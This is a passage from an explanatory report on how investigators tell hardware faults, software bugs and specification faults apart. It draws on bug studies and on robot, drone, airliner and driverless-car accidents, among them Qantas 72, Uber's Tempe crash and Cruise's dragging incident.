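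US law requires employers to have a procedure called lockout/tagout for this kind of work. Before going in, workers cut the machine's power and lock the switch so nobody can turn the machine on while they are inside. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* states that Ajin had such procedures but knew that its supervisors had not enforced them effectively for at least two years. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out the power at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing. Supervisors also entered cells without locking out the power on two other occasions. Nobody in the cell with Elsea had locked out the machines.

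The sensor fault that preceded Elsea's death stopped the line and gave the workers a reason to enter the cell. The robot could move while they were inside because its power had not been locked off. Locking it off would have prevented a restart, whatever the sensor did. If the sensor had worked, Elsea would probably not have entered the cell at that moment, but the next stoppage would have exposed someone to the same danger. Stoppages were common. The summary of Bloomberg's *Inside Alabama's auto jobs boom* (2017) describes frequent robot malfunctions, a maintenance team that was slow to arrive, and a production quota that Elsea's team rarely met.

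The Justice Department's account gives no cause for the sensor fault. The sensor might have been broken or dirty, or it might have correctly detected a badly placed part. The account also doesn't explain why the robot restarted. Some robots wait for a sensor signal and resume their cycle when it arrives. If this one did, clearing the fault could have set it moving as its programmers intended, and an inspection of the robot would have found nothing broken.

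The authorities could establish the employer's failure without settling either question. IndustryWeek lists inadequate guarding and the lack of safety locks for isolating power among the violations OSHA cited. OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) records that Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule, and that in November 2020 a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. The court also put the company on probation under a safety plan. The measures the Justice Department described include a review of the lockout procedures and weekly inspections, but no repair to the sensor.

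Shaw said that 75% of the incidents in the HSE study were within the control of the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for safety. Isolating the machinery could have prevented 30% of those, or just over a fifth of all the incidents studied.

### What injury records hold

Records like OSHA's include an event because someone was hurt, and they describe the injury in more detail than the machine. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists robot accidents under one-line titles. One worker broke a leg while adjusting a sensor on a robot in August 2020, and a robotic arm struck another worker in April 2021, causing a concussion. Investigators can count deaths and fractures from these titles, but they can't tell whether a sensor broke or the code was wrong.

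Longer entries can also leave the type of fault unclear. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* for a 1994 death at Superior Industries International describes a man who was adjusting a machine for a new wheel size. He was holding the robot's controls and "apparently activated the robot" as he bent over to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it. The summary does not rule out a design fault, such as controls that were too easy to press by accident, or a hardware fault, such as a stuck button.

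Some records contain enough detail to rule out a fault in a particular component. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker who entered a robot enclosure in December 2024 to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance correctly stopped the robot, but they could not prevent a restart. A colleague who did not know that anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. A lock on the power switch could have prevented the restart, provided the worker kept the key.

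### Bugs in working robots

When programmers find a bug, they usually describe it in a shared database and link the description to the change that fixed it. Researchers can then classify the cause by reading the description and the fix together.

In *An Empirical Study on Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, Song, Li and colleagues classified 398 bugs that caused errors while a robot was running. They took 135 from a public collection of bugs in packages for ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, and 263 from a company that makes delivery and hotel robots. They attributed 49.25% to software implementation, 24.12% to configuration, 14.82% to "hardware usage" and 11.81% to interaction with the physical environment.

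In 35 of the 59 "hardware usage" bugs, developers had used working hardware wrongly. For example, one robot arm could hit itself because someone had set an improper limit on its elbow joint. The other 24 bugs, 6% of the whole sample, involved hardware that had failed.

The 47 bugs in the environment group are also mixed. In 34 of them, developers had given the robot a wrong model of itself or its surroundings, such as incorrect dimensions for an arm. The other 13 involved conditions nobody had foreseen. In one hotel, for example, interference from the staff's paging devices made a robot move uncontrollably. These 13 are close to specification faults, since the developers had made a wrong assumption about where the robot would work.

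The results differ greatly between the two sources, as percentages calculated from Song and colleagues' counts show.

| Cause | Public collection | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Software implementation | 66% | 41% |
| Configuration | 20% | 26% |
| Hardware that failed | 1% | 9% |
| Working hardware used wrongly | 9% | 9% |
| Physical environment | 4% | 16% |

Failed hardware was about 12 times as common in the company's records as in the public collection, but the ratio is very uncertain because the public collection contains only one such case. The difference is probably because the company has to keep its customers' robots running, and its staff deal with damaged radars as well as coding mistakes. The volunteers and engineers who maintain a public software package cannot repair a stranger's radar, so they have little reason to record that it failed.

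### Which records help people find the cause

Song and colleagues also tested how much different records help with diagnosis. They recreated 23 of the bugs on a food-delivery system with two wheeled robots and a robot arm, and asked five graduate students to find the cause of each, for a total of 115 tasks. The students had up to three hours per bug and began with a description of the failure, the error messages and the logs, in which each program records its own events. If they got stuck, they could ask for traces, which follow a request from one program to the next, and then for trajectories, which show the robot's movements and its estimates of where obstacles were.

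The students solved 28 tasks with logs alone, another 49 after seeing the traces, and 7 more after seeing the trajectories. They failed at the remaining 31. The share of all tasks they solved rose from 24% to 67% and then 73%. The gains of 58.33% and 8.33% in the paper's abstract are shares of the 84 solved tasks.

In one case, a robot moved jerkily because its speed commands bypassed the program meant to smooth them. Every program's log looked normal, but the trace showed that the smoothing program had never run. In another case, a robot stopped at a half-open door that was wide enough for it because someone had set too large a safety margin around obstacles. Three of the five students found that cause, and all three used the robot's trajectory to do so.

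The experiment probably overstates the value of traces. Students who reached the second stage had also spent longer on the problem, and no comparison group got the extra time without the extra data. Prior knowledge also mattered. When a heavily loaded robot stopped because its speed setting was too low to overcome friction, two students who knew about the setting needed only the logs, while two others needed traces. None of the five students could explain why another robot wobbled. Its model file gave the wrong centre of mass, but the logs, traces and trajectories showed no obvious anomaly.

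### Driverless cars and robots with AI

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for driverless cars, but its classification has no hardware category. The bugs came from code changes that developers had labelled as fixes and accepted into the software. Incorrect algorithms accounted for 27.86% of the bugs and incorrect configuration for 27.25%. Faulty documentation, such as errors in manuals, accounted for almost 10%.

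Eighty-one of these bugs stopped the software from building or installing, so they could not have caused a crash on the road. Another 140 directly affected driving, for example the car's speed or position in the lane. Garcia and colleagues marked only five bugs, or 1% of the total, as safety or security problems, because they did so only when the bug report was explicit. They expected that many of the driving bugs were dangerous too.

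The mix of bugs also differed between the two systems. Configuration caused 40% of Autoware's bugs but 14% of Apollo's. Garcia and colleagues traced many of Autoware's build errors to new versions of software it depended on. They found more driving bugs in Apollo, but warned that its developers might have paid more attention to finding and fixing them.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, studied 885 bugs from 80 projects in which AI models help to control a robot's body. They found that 74% of the bugs affected functions specific to such robots, such as grasping objects, learning to move or simulating the physical world, but only 13% had causes specific to them, such as unreliable output from an AI model. Most came from ordinary programming mistakes, and the most common, at nearly 20%, was giving a variable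 the wrong value. Someone who counted bugs only by affected function would therefore wrongly conclude that the new technology caused most of them.

Liao and colleagues kept a bug only if they could reproduce it or if the report included images or video showing how. That made their classifications easier to check but excluded many intermittent faults. A motor that sticks once a month on one robot would rarely qualify. Only three of the 840 symptoms they recorded were failures to interact with hardware, but given this exclusion, the low count is weak evidence that the hardware was reliable.

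### Why the counts disagree

Developers, by contrast, rated hardware as the most frequent cause of system failures in a 2015 survey by Wienke and Wrede, and said that specification problems rarely caused them. Most of the 61 people who completed the survey were university researchers. Yet when 21 respondents described a typical bug, 10 chose a basic programming error, such as a memory leak. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice such errors at once and treat them as part of writing software, so don't count them as system failures. The ratings also come from memory, and research robots may break more often than commercial ones.

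The Ajin death would look different in each kind of record. OSHA recorded a death and violations of safety rules. HSE's scheme would probably put the missing lockout under operation and maintenance. A bug database would include the case only if a programmer had changed the robot's code afterwards, and the entry would concern the restart or the sensor, not the supervisors. Even for this one case, the number of violations depends on how they are counted. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) reported 27 violations by Ajin and two staffing agencies, while OSHA's 2023 statement gave 51 for Ajin alone.

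Categories with the same name can also cover different things. Configuration bugs make up about a quarter of the total in both Song and colleagues' study and Garcia and colleagues' study of driverless cars, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. More than half of the configuration bugs in the driverless-car study were build errors, whereas Song and colleagues counted only bugs that appeared while the robot was running.

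Specification faults are especially easy to miss in a bug database. If a requirement specifies too sharp a turn for a robot, the fix will usually include a code change. A researcher who classifies the bug from that change may record the cause as an incorrect algorithm, even though the old code implemented the requirement correctly. Garcia and colleagues defined causes as mistakes that developers make in code, which excludes mistakes in the requirements. HSE sorted incidents by the stage at which the problem began, so its method was much more likely to find such mistakes.

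The percentages also depend on what each study counts. A bug database normally lists a coding mistake once, even if a thousand robots share it, whereas a thousand worn connectors could produce a thousand repair records. None of these studies divides its counts by hours of operation, so their percentages are not failure rates, and a warehouse owner cannot use them to predict how often a robot will fail because of a bad sensor.

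The choice of record can change a diagnosis. In the earlier example of a robot that swerved into a rack, the replay reproduced the swerve, the sensor readings agreed and the code met its requirements. If investigators start with HSE's 44% as the probability of a specification fault, those results raise it to 89%. If they start with the 4% of the company's robot bugs that Song and colleagues attributed to unforeseen physical conditions, the same results raise it to only 30%. Neither figure is a good starting point for a warehouse robot. The owner's repair records would be better, provided they include worn parts and changed requirements as well as software fixes.

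## What if a sensor or processor fails and the software makes it dangerous?

An accident record that allows only one primary cause works poorly when a false sensor reading does no harm until software acts on it. In such cases, the hardware fault is often only the trigger, and the defect that made it dangerous is in the software or its requirements. Some of the best-documented examples come from aviation, where investigators can check flight-recorder data against detailed simulations. The airliners described here had pilots aboard, but they are comparable to robots and driverless cars because computers moved them without a human command. For about two seconds on one flight, the computers also overrode the captain's attempt to correct them.

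### Two drones that switched off in flight

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands by itself. In December 2024 Amazon was testing a software upgrade for it at a range in Pendleton, Oregon, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. On 16 December one drone dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet, cut the power to all six propellers and crashed. Four minutes later a second drone cut the power to all its propellers at 183 feet above a taxiway and also crashed, DroneXL (2025) reports.

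A bad motor or battery could explain one crash, but two in four minutes suggested a cause the drones shared, such as the new software, the design or the weather. DroneDJ (2025) quotes a statement from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because newly installed software gave an incorrect altitude. The new software had made the drones' lidar sensors, which measure height with reflected laser light, more sensitive. In rain, the sensors falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground. Raindrops also reflect laser light, so a more sensitive sensor could register rain just below the drone as the ground. The rest of the software then stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing.

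Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, might have survived the same false reading. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two metal prongs under the MK27, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. The drone confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. Engineers left the switches off the MK30. At 217 feet, nothing would have pushed the switches in, so the lidar's false reading alone would not have confirmed a landing.

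That argument relies on an anonymous source's description of the voting rule. The NTSB's probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention the switches, the rain or any broken part.

Undoing the update would remove this false reading. A second kind of sensor, or a plausibility check that rejects an instant drop from 200 feet to zero, would also protect the drone if its lidar were dirty or broken. The probable cause does not establish whether the old software would have handled the same rain. Engineers could find out by replaying the raw lidar signals through both versions, if the drones recorded them.

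### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false readings. These units supply other computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Within seconds, the autopilot disconnected and the crew began getting warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. The captain's display fluctuated, so the captain flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which remained steady.

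Two minutes after the false readings began, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond, and it descended 690 feet before climbing back. Within three minutes the nose dropped again, less steeply. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators.

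Turbulence, the pilots and the flight-control computers were all possible causes, and Airbus tested them with a simulator it had used to develop the aircraft. The recorded movements of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, were enough to reproduce the first drop, so turbulence had not contributed. The pilots' recorded stick movements could not account for the elevators' movements, which left the computers. The flight recorder also showed that unit 1 had given angles of attack of about 50.6 degrees around the time of both drops, when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

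The computers push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high, because the wing could otherwise stall and lose lift. Their software had several rules for dealing with false readings:

- It checked all three units every 40 milliseconds and normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median of the three, the software held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
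- If any unit differed too much for more than one second, the software rejected it for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2-second hold, the software took one new average without checking it against the median and without its usual limit on sudden changes.

Two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart could defeat these rules. Airbus reproduced the first drop in the simulator with the following sequence.

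| Time since first spike | Unit 1 | Value used | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged units 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | False spike | 2.3° | Began to hold the last good value |
| Before 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Kept unit 1, because the spike was too short for rejection |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 26° | Ended the hold and accepted the new average unchecked |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 26° | Continued to use the average |
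| After 1.6 s | Normal again | Falling slowly | Limited the speed of the change back |

The 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3, rounded down. The limit on sudden changes, which would normally have softened the jump, did not apply to it but did slow the return to the correct value.

Two protective functions reacted to the false value of 26 degrees. One, which prevents stalls, moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and the other, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The total matches the 10 degrees on the flight recorder. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, which explains why the captain's stick had no effect at first.

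A second spike that began after the hold ended would have started a new hold. If the first spike had lasted longer than one second, the software would have rejected unit 1 and switched to the average of units 2 and 3. So a unit that sent wrong angle-of-attack values continuously would have been less dangerous than one that sent them in short spikes.

The software could have used the median of the three units, as it did for most other measurements. The median of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees is 2.3, so the spike would have had no effect. The designers chose the average instead because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, while the sensor for unit 1 was on the left. When the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong, and the median would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

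The backup computers followed the same rules, so they did not prevent the second drop. Each flight-control computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, and separate teams had written their software from the same specification. The two channels read the units at slightly different moments, so during the first drop they calculated different elevator positions. The system logged a fault in computer 1 and gave control of the elevators to computer 2, which commanded the second drop. In the simulator, Airbus needed at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce that drop. A mechanic who relied only on the fault messages might have replaced a computer that was working as designed.

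The ATSB calls the weakness a "design limitation". It was a specification fault, because the computers followed the rules their designers had given them. Airbus had considered two units failing together and judged it extremely improbable. But its peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal what badly timed spikes from a single unit could do.

The aircraft also met its certification requirements. The fault had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic and considered that rate acceptable under the rules for a hazardous effect. The two protective functions could not have produced such a drop close to the ground.

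Investigators never established exactly what went wrong inside unit 1. Its processor probably put the label for one measurement on the value of another, so the flight-control computers received some other quantity as an angle of attack. The unit worked normally after a restart. It had failed the same way in September 2006, and a different unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008. These three failures are the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. Pure chance is less likely because the same unit failed twice, and the ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight weakness in the processor hardware.

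The ATSB considered many possible triggers, including a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, such as from a naval communication station near Learmonth. It found all of these unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could also have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell whether one had.

Airbus could make the aircraft safer without knowing the trigger. It first gave crews a procedure for handling another failure of this kind. It then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB 2011, safety issue entry).

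### The 2025 A320 event and radiation

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the board's records. The autopilot stayed on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the drop lasted four or five seconds. It probably happened during a switchover of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

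Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the problem could affect about 6,000 jets. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), narrowed the problem to one type of computer, the ELAC B, running one version of its software, L104. Earlier software on the same type of computer was safe. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. On some aircraft mechanics could load it directly, and on others they had to install computers that already had it.

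Radiation can change a value in a computer's memory without damaging the chip. For example, a computer might store the number 2 in eight bits as 00000010. If a high-energy particle flips the second bit from the left, the memory then holds 01000010, which is 66. Engineers call this a single event upset. The next value written to that location will be stored correctly.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how aircraft designers keep such an error from causing a failure. Error-correcting memory can repair flipped bits, but it does not protect the processor's own registers and cache. The main protection is therefore to have several channels perform the same calculation and use the majority result. Software can also add protection. Daniels helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of every critical value, one with all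 its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from another.

A software update can therefore make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation even though nobody has changed the chips. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect its critical data, but calls this a guess because Airbus has released no further details. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function concerned relies on software that Thales is not responsible for.

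Some radiation experts doubt Airbus's suggestion that the Sun was involved. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer write that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre STCE, also reports that no solar particle storm was in progress and that most experts consider a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. Their objection doesn't undermine the rest of Airbus's explanation, because a single cosmic ray can flip a bit on any day. Daniels suspects that such upsets are quite common at cruising altitude.

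Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales question the solar radiation explanation. Their lawyers point out that the French bureau mentioned an ELAC switchover but not solar radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of problems with these computers. If the same problem had occurred across the fleet, an ordinary software fault would be more likely, but no court has tested the claim yet. The switchover fits either explanation, because a flipped bit could have made one computer hand over to the other, or the handover could have exposed a software mistake unrelated to radiation.

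Official findings remain more cautious than Airbus's announcement. The NTSB calls a concern with the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor" and says the investigation is ongoing. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator EASA issued in July 2026, uses the same phrase for an ELAC malfunction and does not mention radiation. It still bans L104 in the affected aircraft but allows other approved versions as well as L103+.

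Removing L104, as the repair did, would cure either a weakness to radiation or an ordinary coding mistake in L104, so years without another such event would fit both explanations. Engineers could learn more by running L104 and L103+ on the same type of computer and deliberately flipping bits in memory. If only L104 then moved the elevators wrongly, Airbus's explanation would be much stronger. If L104 did so during a switchover with no flipped bits, investigators would not need radiation to explain the event.

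Fleet records might also help. Ryden and Dyer report that a solar event on 11 November 2025 briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level. Airbus told airlines to remove L104 17 days later, so investigators could check whether computers running L104 logged more faults on 11 November than those running older software. But because the surge was short, finding no extra faults would not prove much.

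### Choosing what to repair

Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had proved the cause. In the worst case, an unwanted elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure, whereas changing the software took about three hours. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates the labour cost at $255 per aircraft for about 550 aircraft in the United States. According to AeroMorning, Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk that pilots would lose control in flight, so going back to L103+ meant giving up that safety improvement, at least for a time.

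The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a design decision can turn one false sensor reading into a disaster. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down, relied on only one at a time. Boeing's designers had not made MCAS compare the two, whereas the A330's designers had compared three units but missed one pattern of spikes. On both 737 MAX flights, the sensor MCAS relied on gave falsely high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

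Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and disable MCAS if they disagree too much. The software can do this without identifying which sensor is wrong.

The part most worth fixing can therefore be different from the part that broke. A change to the software or its requirements can protect a whole fleet, even from false readings whose cause nobody has identified, but the hardware may still need fixing. On Qantas 72, the false data also set off stall and overspeed warnings that distracted the crew for the rest of the flight, and a better angle-of-attack algorithm in the flight-control computers would not have stopped them. At Airbus's request, the manufacturer of the faulty unit improved the unit's ability to detect errors in the data it sends.

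## How is a flawed specification recognised when every part worked?

On Qantas flight 72, one unit sent false data. In other accidents, a machine kills someone or destroys itself, and investigators find no broken part or coding mistake. They then have reason to suspect the specification, but these findings don't prove it was flawed, because an intermittent fault that nobody could reproduce would lead to the same findings.

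### The test

The evidence for a specification fault is strong when four things are true:

- The parts pass inspection.
- The code meets its requirements.
- A replay of the recorded inputs reproduces the behaviour.
- The behaviour disappears only when engineers change a requirement or an objective (the goal or score that guides the software's choices).

The warehouse robot that turned away from a worker's arm and hit a rack meets all four conditions. With a new sensor or another computer, the robot would still turn sharply at half a metre. If engineers change the rule to "stop at half a metre" and rerun the case in a simulator, the robot hits neither the arm nor the rack.

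The last condition is not enough, because a new requirement can also compensate for a broken part, as Airbus's new algorithm did on the A330. The new requirement must also let the machine do its job. A rule that the robot must never move would prevent every collision, but the robot could not work. Engineers can check this by simulating ordinary working days under the new rule and counting how often the robot stops unnecessarily.

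If nobody wrote the requirement down, reviewers can compare the code with a substitute, such as traffic law or the behaviour of a careful human driver, but then they are partly deciding what the requirement should have been.

The test is least reliable for learned components. Suppose developers retrain the detector that missed the man with the cardboard, adding thousands of pictures of people carrying large objects, and it now finds him. The new pictures could count as a correction to the software or a change to its specification. Retraining also changes how the detector responds to many other inputs, and a detector retrained on only the old pictures might have found the man by luck.

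### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators found no mechanical problem that could have contributed to the crash, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

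Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The problem was how the software interpreted these readings.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
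| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it assumed they would stay where they were.

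The car first detected the pedestrian 4.1 seconds before its software placed her partly in its lane. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered nearly six metres in that time, and a continuous record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. But the software kept restarting that record, and each time it kept a classification long enough to use the new positions, it combined them with the wrong goal for her.

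The designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its operators trained with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and some reported meeting real ones. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

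A reviewer who compared the code with the design would have approved the rule that discarded past positions, because the designers had chosen it. The wrong classifications are harder to assign to a fault type, because without a written limit on such mistakes, nobody can say whether the classifier fell short of its requirements. The NTSB expected a developmental system to make mistakes of this kind and criticised Uber for providing too little protection against them.

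### A delay to prevent false alarms

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green's critique of the official findings, calls the delay "a feature, not a bug". During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began.

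The delay was a trade-off between two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real and q the chance that the operator fails to deal with it in time. M is the harm done by a missed hazard and F the harm done by a needless emergency stop. As a simplification, braking at once does less harm than waiting when

p × q × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. If the operator fails to react only once in 100 emergencies, the car should brake at once when p, the probability that the hazard is real, is above about 9%. If the operator is looking at a phone and will not react, the car should brake when p is above 0.1%. These invented numbers show that a delay can be reasonable with an attentive operator and dangerous with a distracted one. A code review cannot detect the problem, because the code is the same in both cases.

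The delay was one of several limits on braking. The software also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed at least 27 metres to stop.

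The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at about 35 if it had braked immediately, as hard as its limits allowed. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber also changed the other limits. Predicting her path a few seconds earlier would have helped far more.

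Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. In the simulation, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her, braked with more than four seconds left and avoided her. This is good evidence that different software could have prevented the crash, but it does not show that the changed requirements would have been enough on their own, because the new version also classified her correctly. To test the requirements separately, Uber could have fed the original, wrong classifications into the new path-prediction rules.

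Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so this result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course, and it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

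### The operator as probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while looking at a personal phone. The phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's system depended on the operator to intervene in emergencies.

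Green objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own explanation that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for rare failures. The operator had completed the same route 72 times without such an accident. Green argues that the NTSB chose the human action closest in time to the crash, although the driving system had also failed just before impact. The statement of probable cause lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, but does not mention the driving system's failure.

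Green also doubts that an attentive operator would have avoided the pedestrian. The engineering firm Exponent's analysis of a later crash, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, offers some support. Exponent cites research in which drivers took about two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. In Tempe, a driver who first noticed the pedestrian when the road straightened would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A typical attentive driver might therefore have hit her, though probably at a lower speed, which is consistent with the NTSB's wording.

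Inattention and a specification fault can both have caused the same death. An attentive operator might have prevented it, and so might better rules for predicting paths. The design's assumption that one person would keep watching is also part of the specification. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have revealed phone use.

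### Cruise's pull-over rule

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would not have driven on without investigating.

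Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or a software fault contributed. The maintenance records contained one possible lead: the car had requested recalibration of its right front camera that morning. Technicians cleaned the sensors, and calibration tests confirmed that this had resolved the problem.

Just before the collision, the car blocked most of the lidar sensors' view of the pedestrian, leaving only her raised leg visible, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data were inconsistent, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the rule for this side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

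The car was already in the outermost lane, but someone had mislabelled the lane's edge in its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car set off again, dragging the person underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. The software then stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which it treated as a malfunction, not because it had detected a person.

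According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the car mistook the impact for a side collision. In this report's terms, the car's wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position was an error, and the specification fault was a rule that let one uncertain estimate decide whether a car could move after hitting someone. Requiring the car to stay still after any contact with a person until someone had checked would have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong position and the wrong map.

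But the case also involved an ordinary data error, a mislabelled map. A correct map might have kept the car where it was too. So whether Exponent was right to find no software faults depends partly on whether the map counts as software.

The car also classified the pedestrian inconsistently, as Uber's car had in Tempe, but this did not affect what it did after the collision. Cruise's designers had allowed for uncertain classifications by having the car treat everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, but they had not made a similar allowance for uncertain positions.

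Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data. Exponent says that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software, and that Cruise's wider safety systems and culture were outside its remit. Its analysis is therefore stronger evidence for the sequence of events than for the absence of other faults.

### ispace's Moon landing

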